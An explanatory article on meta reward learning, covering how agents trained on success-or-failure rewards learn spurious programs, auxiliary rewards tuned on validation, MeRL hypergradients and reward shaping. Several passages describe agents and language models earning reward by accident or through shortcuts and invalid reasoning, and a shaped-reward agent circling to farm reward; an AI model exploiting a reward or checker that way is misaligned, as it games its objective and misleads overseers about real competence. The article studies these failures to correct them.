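# Meta Reward Learning: Tuning a Second Reward Function on an Agent's Held-Out Performance

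## Why success-or-failure rewards can teach the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by acting and collecting reward. Meta reward learning is a technique for agents whose only feedback is success or failure. Such an agent can succeed by accident, and the behaviour it learns from that success then fails on new tasks. Meta reward learning adds a second, learned reward and tunes it so that an agent trained on it does well on tasks kept out of its training. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) named the technique in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* and tested it on answering questions about tables and following directions through a maze.

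A context is one task instance, such as a question with its table or an instruction with its maze. The agent responds with a trajectory, its complete sequence of actions in that context. For a table question, the trajectory is a program in a small query language, which a computer runs on the table. The agent has no correct program to copy. Its only feedback is the outcome reward, written $R$, which is 1 if the trajectory reaches the goal or the right answer and 0 otherwise.

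The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each trajectory $a$ in a context $x$. The $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, here the weights of a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ so that rewarded trajectories become more probable. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm, samples a handful of trajectories from the current policy, scores them, and shifts $\theta$ towards the ones that beat a baseline score. (If every sample scores 0, there is nothing to shift towards.)

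A high success rate on the training questions is of little use in itself, because their answers are already known. Researchers therefore divide the contexts into three sets. The policy learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to tune the parts of the system outside the policy, which in meta reward learning include the second reward. They use the test set only at the end, when the agent gets one try per context, using the most probable trajectory that a search of its policy can find. In WikiTableQuestions, one of the two table benchmarks in the 2019 paper, the test tables are also new, and some have column names that never appeared in training.

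### A medal table and a maze

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate accidental success with the question of which nation won the most silver medals, asked of this table:

| Nation | Silver | Gold | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GBR | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| CHN | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| RUS | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GER | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| JPN | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| FRA | 1 | 2 | 7 |

One program finds the row with the most silver and returns its nation, "USA". Two others, which pick the row with the most gold and the row with the best rank, also return "USA". All three earn a reward of 1, but only the first matches the question. The other two are spurious trajectories, meaning they earn the outcome reward for the wrong reason.

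Now exchange the silver counts of the USA and Britain and leave everything else alone. The top of the table becomes:

| Nation | Silver | Gold | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| GBR | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| CHN | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The right answer is now "GBR". The most-silver program returns it, while the most-gold and best-rank programs still return "USA" and earn 0. Those two still agree, as they will on almost any medal table that ranks nations by gold. A new table exposes a program that was right by accident only if it breaks the coincidence that made the program right.

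Altered tables of this kind go back to Pasupat and Liang (2016), who reshuffled the cells within each column and asked crowd workers to answer the question again, in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*. They also found that, on average, about 25,000 programs up to a fixed size in their query language returned the right answer to a training question. For the questions where they had written a correct program by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. This suggests that most of the programs that return the right answer to a typical question do so by accident, though many are correct.

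The maze task has the same flaw. The agent reads "Right Up Up Right" and has to reach a goal two squares to the right and two squares up. It is blind, so it can handle new commands only by reading them correctly, as Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) point out in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Following the text reaches the goal, but so does stepping left and back before following it. An agent that had the words "Right" and "Up" the wrong way round would go up, right, right, up, which also reaches the goal and earns full reward. Given "Right Right Up", the same agent would end up on the wrong square.

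### Sparse rewards and underspecified rewards

Success-or-failure rewards are sparse and underspecified, and these two problems need different fixes. Very few trajectories earn a sparse reward, so an agent can search for a long time and learn nothing. An underspecified reward gives accidental success the same score as purposeful success.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) encountered both problems in *From Language to Programs*. In their task, a program has to rearrange a small scene to match a few sentences, and the reward depends only on the final arrangement. One of their three domains allows more than $10^{15}$ well-formed programs. Across their experiments, an average example had at least 1,600 programs that produced the right arrangement. Rewards are sparse because it is hard to find any of these programs by chance. But almost all of the 1,600 are spurious. For example, one sentence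 concerns a man in a yellow hat, and a spurious program gets the right result by moving whoever wears a red shirt. A policy that learns from this program will associate yellow hats with red shirts.

Better search helps with sparse rewards, but it can make underspecification worse because a wider search also finds more programs that succeed by accident. Which problem matters more depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that when a single program has to fit several input-output examples, accidental success is less of a worry and the main obstacle is finding a program at all. A table question usually comes with only one table and one answer, so accidental success is more of a worry there.

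### The memory buffer, and where the probability goes

A sensible remedy for sparse rewards is to write successes down. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, did this with an algorithm known as MAPO, on which the 2019 work builds. MAPO keeps a memory buffer $B$ for each context, holding the successful trajectories found so far. Its objective is the ordinary one, the expected reward, but it splits the sum in two:

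$$\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,R(a) \;=\; \sum_{a \in B} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,R(a) \;+\; \sum_{a \notin B} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,R(a)$$

If the buffer is small, the algorithm can go through it trajectory by trajectory and compute that part of the gradient exactly. For everything outside the buffer it samples from the policy and discards any sample that the buffer already contains. Less of the estimate is then left to chance, and the agent cannot lose a success it has once found. MAPO also sets a floor. An untrained policy gives its rare successes almost no probability, and ordinary training would pass over them, so the algorithm treats the buffer's total probability as if it were never below some constant. (The scheme assumes that running the same trajectory twice gives the same reward, which holds for programs on tables.)

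None of this touches underspecification. When $R$ is either 0 or 1, all the failures drop out of the sum, and the expected reward in a context is just

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^+(x)} \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$ is the set of successful trajectories. In words, it is the total probability of success. Suppose a policy gives the most-silver program a probability of 0.9 and spends the other 0.1 on failures. Its expected reward on the original medal table is 0.9. Move the whole 0.9 to the most-gold program and the expected reward is still 0.9. Divide it equally among the three programs and the figure is again 0.9. Many versions of the objective add a bonus for entropy, meaning for a policy that spreads its probability widely. That bonus favours the three-way division, but it has no preference for silver over gold.

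The objective is neutral between successes, but learning favours those that are already more probable. The gradient of the sum above is $\sum \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ over the successful trajectories, so each success gets a push in proportion to its current probability. Guu and colleagues calculate that a spurious program that starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one gets roughly 99% of the push. Spurious programs often do start ahead. Some are short, and a policy that chooses each symbol more or less at random gives short programs far more probability than long ones. Spurious programs also far outnumber correct ones, so the search tends to find a spurious one first.

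Giving every success in the buffer the same weight would remove this advantage, but it would also train the policy on programs that succeed by accident as strongly as on correct ones. An example from Liang and colleagues is the program 2+2 as an answer to "what is two times two".

Training a single policy on thousands of contexts presumably removes the crudest accidental successes. The most-gold rule, for example, loses reward on every training table where the gold and silver leaders differ. But a large neural network has enough capacity to be right for different reasons on different tables. Agarwal and colleagues add that any preference the policy develops among successful programs may be needlessly complicated. The policy writes its program one symbol at a time, with limited access to features of the whole, such as the program's length or how well its contents match the question. Their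 second reward scores such features.

Programs that reach the right answer by accident do survive training. Agarwal and colleagues print several programs from a policy trained with MAPO. For a question about the most dense tree in India, the policy's program picked the densest tree in the entire table, which was the right answer because that tree happened to be Indian. For a question about how many languages had at least 20,000 speakers, the program counted those with more than 20,000 and also got the right answer.

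### Right answers from wrong reasoning in language models

Since then, the same kind of reward has become a standard way to train language models on mathematics and code, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and an automatic checker compares the answer with the known one. Here the question is the context and the full written response is the trajectory. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) isolates the part of the common algorithms' objective that comes from the checker and shows that it is the total probability of the correct responses, the same quantity as in MAPO.

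Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning. Across three models, 20% to 40% of the correct responses to a set of mathematics problems contained at least one logically invalid step. They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct responses with an invalid step stayed at about 30%.

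To test whether the flaws do harm, Ding and colleagues also scored flawed successes as failures during training. The resulting model improved more slowly at first but did better on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition than the one trained on outcome reward alone. They conclude that flawed successes help a weak model learn but hinder a stronger one. This fits the table case fairly well, though discarding every accidental success from the start may slow learning.

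An invalid step may not be what produced the answer, so the 30% should be read with caution. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in correct solutions from a small model trained on outcome reward. Of the 131 flaws, 15 were harmless to the result, like finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $|x|$. Others were spurious in the same way as the medal table. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

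A second worry is that Ding and colleagues used another language model as the judge. Chess avoids this problem because an engine can check each claim about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3-8B to set out its analysis in a fixed format, then trained it on outcome reward. The share of positions in which it found the best move rose from 21% to 53%. But over the same training, its estimates of each side's winning chances got worse, with the average error rising from 0.31 to 0.45. It also became less consistent, recommending the move it had itself rated highest in 72% of positions, down from 96%.

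In the table task, the program produces the answer, but a language model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a small model's reasoning short at various points and checked whether its answer changed. After outcome-reward training, the cuts made very little difference on 18 of 40 tasks. Bad written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of an accidental success than a bad program is, because the model may have reached its answer another way.

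The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited frontier models on science and mathematics questions and judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, came from guessing, enumeration or some other shortcut. The rate rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Some of the methods counted as shortcuts are logically valid. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product and did so by testing numbers near the sixth root. Prime factorisation is unique, so a match proves the answer correct, and calling the method wrong is a judgement about what the question was for. On the other hand, the paper's automatic detector caught only 61% of the cases that human experts had flagged.

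Some evidence looks more favourable to outcome rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and finds that training on outcome reward raises this score too, including on unseen questions. But the score can rise even if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays the same. Suppose a model's accuracy goes from 40% to 60%, and 30% of its correct answers have flawed reasoning both before and after training. Correct answers with sound reasoning then go from 28% of all responses to 42%, and correct answers with flawed reasoning go from 12% to 18%.

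## The second reward and the score it is tuned on

The outcome reward is the same for the most-silver and most-gold programs, so meta reward learning trains the policy on a second reward, the auxiliary reward $R_\phi$, which can be higher for one success than for another. Its parameters, $\phi$, are a short list of numbers. They are hard to choose because nobody has marked which successes were accidental. Agarwal and colleagues judge each setting of $\phi$ by the validation score of the policy it produces.

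### Two problems, one inside the other

In symbols, the task is to find

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi).$$

The right-hand side describes the inner loop, which holds $\phi$ fixed and trains a policy to maximize the auxiliary reward. The resulting parameters, $\theta^*(\phi)$, depend on $\phi$ because a different reward would have produced a different policy. The left-hand side describes the outer loop, which searches for the $\phi$ whose trained policy performs best on the validation set.

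The two loops use different scores:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{x \in \text{train}} \Big[ \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,R_\phi(a \mid x) + \tau H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

$$J_{\text{val}}(\theta) = \sum_{x \in \text{val}} \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,R(a \mid x)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy, and $\tau$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. In practice, the sums over trajectories cover only the successes that the agent has found and stored. The validation score uses the plain outcome reward $R$. If it used $R_\phi$, the outer loop could raise the score by multiplying every number in $\phi$ by ten, without improving the policy. With $R$, $\phi$ can change the score only by changing what the policy learns. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this indirect influence makes the tuning less vulnerable to accidental successes on the validation set.

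Such a problem is called bilevel reinforcement learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) defines it in the same way, with the outer objective evaluated at the solution of the inner problem. Solving it exactly is infeasible for neural networks, because each $\theta^*(\phi)$ is a fully trained policy. MeRL, the gradient-based version from 2019, replaces the full training with a single policy update, and BoRL, the Bayesian-optimisation version, replaces it with a training run of fixed length.

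Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) pose the same pair of problems for simulated robots in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent trains in one simulated world with standard physics. The validation set is 25 copies of that world in which two physical quantities, such as mass and friction, are larger or smaller than normal. They imagine a developer who sees everything in training but gets only a score from validation. For instance, a company might train an agent to find security holes in its own test network, then have a client run the agent on a private system and report how well it did.

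That developer cannot train on the validation worlds. Researchers who work on table questions could train on their validation questions, since they have the answers. But adding those questions to the training set would only give the policy more chances to earn reward by accident. The outer loop instead uses them to check what the policy learned from other questions.

Agarwal and colleagues use the validation set this way because they hypothesize that fitting a policy to spurious trajectories makes it worse on contexts it has not seen. If so, validation success carries information about which trajectories were spurious, and a reward tuned on it should come to favour the others. Suppose the validation set has ten questions about who won the most silver medals, and in four of the tables the leader in gold also leads in silver. A policy that has learned the most-gold rule gets four right, while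 one that has learned the most-silver rule gets all ten. The outer loop will then keep the $\phi$ that led to the most-silver rule, even though it has no label for the correct program. However, a policy can also fail on new contexts for other reasons, and some accidental rules carry over to new contexts quite well. Agarwal and colleagues write that they did not know before running the experiments whether either of their versions would work.

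### A weighted sum behind a gate

The auxiliary reward of 2019 has a simple form:

$$R_\phi(a \mid x) = \phi^{\top} f(a,x)\cdot R(a \mid x)$$

Here $f(a,x)$ is a list of features, which are numbers that describe the finished trajectory in its context. The list $\phi$ holds one weight per feature, and $\phi^{\top} f$ is the weighted sum. A failure has an outcome reward of $R = 0$, so it receives nothing whatever its features, while a success receives its weighted sum. This means $\phi$ can only rank the successes.

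The gate makes the learning problem easier. Agarwal and colleagues point out that without it, a scoring function would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as purposeful successes from accidental ones. The gate also limits the auxiliary reward to contexts with a known answer, because $R$ cannot be computed without one. The auxiliary reward is not available at test time, so any preference it taught must already be in the policy's weights.

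There are 11 features for table questions. A preprocessing step first picks out the question's entities, which are its numbers, its dates and any phrases that also appear in a cell of the table. It also weights each column by how well its name matches a phrase in the question. Six of the features measure how many of the entities the agent's program uses, with variants that count dates, phrases and numbers separately or give longer entities more weight. Three measure how well the columns the program uses match the question. One is the program's length, and the last is the total of matched entities and columns divided by that length.

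In the question about the densest tree in India, the features can favor different programs. "India" appears in the table, so it counts as an entity. The spurious program, which picks the densest tree in the whole table, doesn't use it. A program that first narrows the table to India does, but is one step longer. If the reward favors both short programs and programs that use the question's entities, someone has to decide how many extra steps using an entity justifies. Agarwal and colleagues say that such relative weights are hard to set by hand, and the outer loop tunes them.

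### Scoring the medal programs

In "Which nation won the most silver medals?", two words, "nation" and "silver", match column names. This example uses only two features to keep the arithmetic short. The first is the share of the matched columns that the program uses, with a weight of 1. The second is the program's length as a fraction of the maximum allowed, with a weight of −0.4. This fraction is 0.5 for all the programs here. These numbers are invented. The table adds a fourth program, which looks for the fewest silver medals and gets the answer wrong.

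| Program | Matched columns used | Length | Weighted sum | Outcome reward | Auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most silver | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Most gold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Best rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fewest silver | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The fewest-silver program has the same features as the correct one, and only the gate keeps it from earning 0.8.

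A policy that gives the most-gold program a probability of 0.9 and the most-silver program 0.1 succeeds on this table every time. Its expected outcome reward is 1, the maximum, so no change to the policy can increase it. Its expected auxiliary reward is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. Moving all the probability to the most-silver program would raise this to 0.8, so training on the auxiliary reward shifts the policy toward that program.

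The size of the gap between auxiliary rewards matters as well as their order. With the entropy bonus included, a policy that could set every program's probability freely would do best by making each one proportional to $e^{R_\phi/\tau}$. The most-silver program would then be $e^{0.5/\tau}$ times as probable as the most-gold program, which is about 148 times for $\tau = 0.1$ but only 2.7 times for $\tau = 0.5$. A small gap also has little effect at first if a spurious program starts out much more probable than the correct one. In Guu and colleagues' example, the spurious program starts out a hundred times as probable, and auxiliary rewards of 0.3 for it and 0.8 for the correct program would at first lower its share of the push only from about 99% to about 97%. The ranking takes effect mainly later in training, when failing programs have little probability left and a successful program can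 gain much only if other successful programs lose some.

The weighted sum can be negative. If the weight on matched columns were 0 instead of 1, all three successes would score −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for failing, and the policy would learn to avoid the right answer. The outer loop should reject such a setting, because the resulting policy would do very poorly on the validation set. In the maze, MeRL avoids the problem by applying a softmax to the weighted sums of the trajectories available for an instruction, of which there are at most ten. The softmax turns these sums into positive numbers that add up to 1.

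### Counting words and moves in the maze

The 272 maze features are cruder. Each compares two counts and is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Sixteen of them compare how often one of the four command words occurs with how often the agent makes one of the four moves. For example, one feature is 1 if "Right" occurs in the instruction as often as the agent moves right. The other 256 do the same for pairs of words and pairs of moves.

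For the instruction "Right Up Up Right", the trajectory that steps left and back before following it contains three moves to the right, but the text contains "Right" only twice, so the feature for "Right" and right is 0. The agent that swaps the meanings of the two words goes up, right, right, up. This path has two moves of each kind, like the correct path, so all sixteen single-word features are the same for both. The pair features can distinguish them if a pair means two neighbours in the sequence, because "Up Up" occurs once in the instruction, and two consecutive up moves occur once in the correct path but never in the wrong one.

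Agarwal and colleagues do not learn 272 separate weights. They learn one for each of the sixteen single comparisons and build the weight for a pair of words $ab$ and a pair of moves $cd$ from those:

$$w_{ab,cd} = \alpha\, w_{ac}\, w_{bd} + \beta\, w_{ad}\, w_{bc}$$

The first term is large if word $a$ goes with move $c$ and word $b$ with move $d$, so that the moves come in the same order as the words. The second is large if they come in the opposite order, which is useful because the agent receives its instructions backwards in the experiments. Both terms reflect a rather strong assumption by the designers about how instructions work. Including $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the outer loop has 18 numbers to tune.

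### Why the policy needs a separate reward

A preference for short programs that use the question's words is easier to build into the auxiliary reward than to learn in the policy. The policy writes one symbol at a time, but a fact such as "this program uses every entity in the question" only becomes true or false at the end. To act on it, the policy would have to keep track of it through every earlier choice. The auxiliary reward scores the finished program, so it can be computed by counting what is there. Experts can also use it to encode what they know about good programs.

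The general idea that a designer may do well to give an agent a reward different from the designer's own goal is older than the 2019 paper. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) that this can help when the agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals. An agent with unlimited data and a perfect search would presumably gain little from it. The table agent is limited because it learns from a fixed set of questions, and its designer wants it to do well on others. Rewarding it for raw success on the training questions is then a poor way to get what the designer wants, even though the designer will measure raw success in the end.

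### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Adding hints to a reward is a standard practice called reward shaping, and it can fail in a well-known way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simpler example in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step gives a reward of $-1$, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of $2 - 1 = 1$, and the agent can repeat them for ever.

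The remedy comes from the paper that the slides present. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and let the hint for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $a$ is a single action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent values reward less the later it comes. In Klassen's example the step back now costs an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2 and the agent has no reason to circle. In general, when one adds up the hints along a trajectory of $T$ steps, everything in between cancels:

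$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$. The hints can therefore speed up learning but cannot change which policies are best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other form of hint is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

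This guarantee is the wrong property for an underspecified reward. For a table question, the starting state is an empty program, so potential-based hints add the same constant to the most-silver, most-gold and best-rank programs. The hints might help the agent find one of the three sooner, which is useful when rewards are sparse, but the three remain tied. Meta reward learning is meant to break the tie, so it has to give up the guarantee. In the terms of the 1999 paper, the auxiliary reward adds $(\phi^{\top} f - 1)\,R$ to the outcome reward at the end of the trajectory. This amount differs from one successful program to another, which no difference of potentials would allow.

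Part of the guarantee still holds in a single context. If every success has a positive weighted sum, the trajectory with the highest auxiliary reward is still a success, because failures get 0. Training on the auxiliary reward then narrows the set of best trajectories without adding any failures. This can fail across many contexts, because the same network is used for all of them. Suppose a policy can either answer one question with a program whose auxiliary reward is 0.8 and get a second question wrong, or answer both with programs whose auxiliary rewards are 0.3 each. The first option has the higher total, 0.8 compared with 0.6, although it succeeds half as often.

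Bahrpeyma (2026) surveyed reward shaping in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Among its 21 entries, he found no method that both chooses its hints by measured performance and provably keeps the best policies unchanged, though he notes that this does not prove the combination impossible. He suggests that the most promising way to get both is to learn the potential and compute the hints from it. That seems right when the task reward matches what the designer wants and is merely slow to learn from. But if the task reward does not distinguish a correct program from one that gets the right answer by luck, a learned potential would have the same problem.

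### What the weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum gives each feature the same importance in every context. It cannot favor short programs for simple questions and longer ones for complicated questions unless someone adds a feature that combines program length with question complexity. The eleventh table feature, which divides matches by length, is a hand-made combination of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a neural network in future work.

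The auxiliary reward also arrives only once, at the end. If a program scores badly because it used the wrong column, the score applies to the whole program, and the policy has to learn from many examples which symbol was at fault. Agarwal and colleagues list rewards for intermediate steps as another extension. Usaratniwart and colleagues give their robot agents such a reward, adding a weighted sum of the robot's current state and action to the ordinary reward at every time step. This reward has no gate, since the tasks have no single moment of success, so badly set weights could reward the robot for behaviour that makes no progress on the task, as happened with the bicycle. The validation score is the only safeguard against this.

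The most basic limit is that the auxiliary reward cannot separate two trajectories with the same features. For the question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers, the correct program and the spurious one differ only in whether they count a language with exactly 20,000. Both are two steps long and use the same number and column. All 11 features are equal, so the two programs earn the same auxiliary reward whatever $\phi$ is. The policy that Agarwal and colleagues trained with MeRL chose the correct program, but the auxiliary reward on that question cannot be the reason. The policy may have learned the meaning of "at least" from other questions, or it may have chosen correctly by chance.

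The designers chose the features, and so largely defined what a purposeful success looks like. The method needs no demonstrations or labels marking programs as right or wrong, but its features assume that a good program tends to be short and to use the words of the question. The outer loop adjusts how much each part of that assumption counts, and can reverse a part by making its weight negative, but it cannot add a consideration that the designers left out.

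## Tuning the reward by gradients through the agent's learning

MeRL, the gradient-based version, adjusts the feature weights while the policy is still learning. After each policy update, it calculates how slightly different weights would have changed that update, and whether the change would have helped on the validation contexts. (MeRLa, a method with a similar name, is something else. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fits its extra reward to pairs of preferred and rejected answers and freezes it before the policy starts to train.)

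### One round of MeRL

MeRL keeps two memory buffers of successful trajectories, one for training contexts and one for validation contexts. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training contexts and another of validation contexts.
2. Run the current policy on all of them and add any new successes to the matching buffer.
3. Take one policy step on the auxiliary reward, using the stored training successes. This moves the policy's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
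4. Measure validation success at $\theta'$, using the stored validation successes, and differentiate it with respect to $\phi$.
5. Take one step on $\phi$, keep $\theta'$, and begin the next round.

In symbols, the two updates are

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi), \qquad \phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi J_{\text{val}}(\theta').$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the maze features. Agarwal and colleagues print both updates with minus signs, the convention for minimising a loss, but they say they want to maximise both objectives, so the signs should be plus.

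MeRL keeps each policy step, so the policy and its reward change together throughout training. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage over BoRL, because the reward can adapt as the policy learns. It also means that the final $\phi$ may not be a good reward for training a new policy from scratch.

In the 2019 experiments, the reward had a smaller step size than the policy. On WikiTableQuestions, the step size was 0.0025 for the reward and 0.0258 for the policy. On WikiSQL, the other table benchmark, they were 0.00064 and 0.0015, and in the maze they were 0.00015 and 0.042.

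### The derivative of validation success

The reward weights affect validation success only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial \phi_j} = \nabla J_{\text{val}}(\theta')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi_j}.$$

This is the hypergradient for weight $j$. Its first factor is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to improve validation success. The other factor is the distance and direction that $\theta'$ would have shifted if weight $j$ had been slightly larger. To find it, write out the gradient that the policy step follows:

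$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B(x)} \phi^{\top} f(a,x)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \;+\; \tau \sum_x \nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Everything in the buffer $B(x)$ is a success, so the outcome reward is 1 throughout and the gate disappears from the formula. Each stored trajectory pushes the parameters along its own gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, the direction that makes it more probable, and the size of the push is its weighted sum of features. If $\phi_j$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, each push grows by $\delta f_j(a,x)$. The entropy bonus does not involve $\phi$ and drops out. MeRL also treats the starting point $\theta$ as fixed, so

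$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial \phi_j} = \alpha\,\nabla J_{\text{val}}(\theta')^{\top} \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B(x)} f_j(a,x)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

A feature's weight increases when learning from the trajectories that contain it moves the policy in a direction that improves performance on validation contexts, and decreases when that learning moves the policy the other way.

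Suppose a policy has two parameters and the training buffer holds two successes, A and B. The first feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second feature is the reverse. The validation gradient is $(1, 0.2)$ and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Trajectory | Its policy gradient | Product with the validation gradient | Gradient of its feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.018 |
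| B | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.06 | −0.006 |

The first weight goes up and the second goes down.

If both weights start at 1, the policy step is $0.1 \times (0.1, 0.1) = (0.01, 0.01)$, which raises validation success by about 0.012. With $\beta = 10$, the new weights are 1.18 and 0.94. If the gradients stayed the same, the next policy step would be $(0.0142, 0.007)$ and would raise validation success by about 0.0156. The policy still learns from B, only a little less, and removing B's influence would take many such rounds.

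The two weights now add up to 2.12 instead of 2. If most successes help on validation contexts, most weights grow, and larger weights make every policy step longer. Part of what MeRL learns may therefore be a larger step size rather than a better ranking of successes. The softmax in the maze prevents this because the rewards for an instruction always add up to 1.

### Why validation success comes from a buffer

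Accuracy, the obvious measure of validation success, is the share of validation contexts in which the policy's most probable trajectory succeeds. It has no useful derivative because it stays constant under almost every small change to the parameters, then jumps when a right program and a wrong one swap places as the most probable. For example, if a policy gives the right program a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45, raising the first to 0.42 leaves the wrong program on top and accuracy unchanged.

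MeRL instead adds up the probabilities that the policy gives to the stored validation successes. This sum changes smoothly with $\theta'$, and in the example it rises by 0.02.

The buffer needs some initial successes, which Agarwal and colleagues collect with policies trained on the plain outcome reward. For tables they use beam search, which extends several promising partial programs at once, and in the maze they take the most probable action at each step. The policy then adds more successes as it trains.

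This makes the validation score depend on what the search has found. A validation question with no stored success contributes nothing. Worse, if the only stored success for a silver-medal question is the most-gold program, moving the policy towards the most-silver program lowers the score on that question until a run of the policy finds the most-silver program and stores it. The validation score affects the reward only indirectly, so a bad buffer on one question can shift $\phi$ only slightly. But this won't help if the same kind of spurious program dominates the buffers of many questions.

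### The cost of looking one step ahead

The outer problem is to find the reward that produces the best policy at the end of training. MeRL instead optimizes the reward for the policy after one more step, which can give a different reward.

In the earlier example of ten validation questions about silver medals, the most-gold rule is right on four and the most-silver rule on all ten. Suppose the policy already writes the most-gold program fairly often, so one step towards it raises its probability by 0.05 on every question. The most-silver program is rare, so one step towards it adds only 0.01. The step towards gold raises average validation success by $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$, and the step towards silver raises it by 0.01. Judged by a single step, the most-gold program looks twice as good, although a policy trained fully on it would reach only 40% success, compared with 100% for the most-silver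 program. The hypergradient has this bias because each trajectory's contribution to the policy update is still proportional to its current probability.

MeRL probably benefits from starting with a policy already trained on the outcome reward, as Agarwal and colleagues do in the maze and on WikiTableQuestions, though not on WikiSQL. Such a policy has few failures left to turn into successes, so the ranking of successes matters from the first step. But it may already have settled on spurious programs. MeRL also follows gradients from its starting point, so it can stop at a poor local optimum. Agarwal and colleagues suggest random restarts or annealing as improvements.

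The same bias appears when people tune the step size of ordinary training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) uses a simple noisy quadratic loss to compare the best schedule of step sizes with a greedy one that minimises the loss one step ahead. The greedy schedule is optimal if there is no noise, or if the loss curves equally in every direction. It does poorly when there is noise and the curvature is uneven, as in most neural network training.

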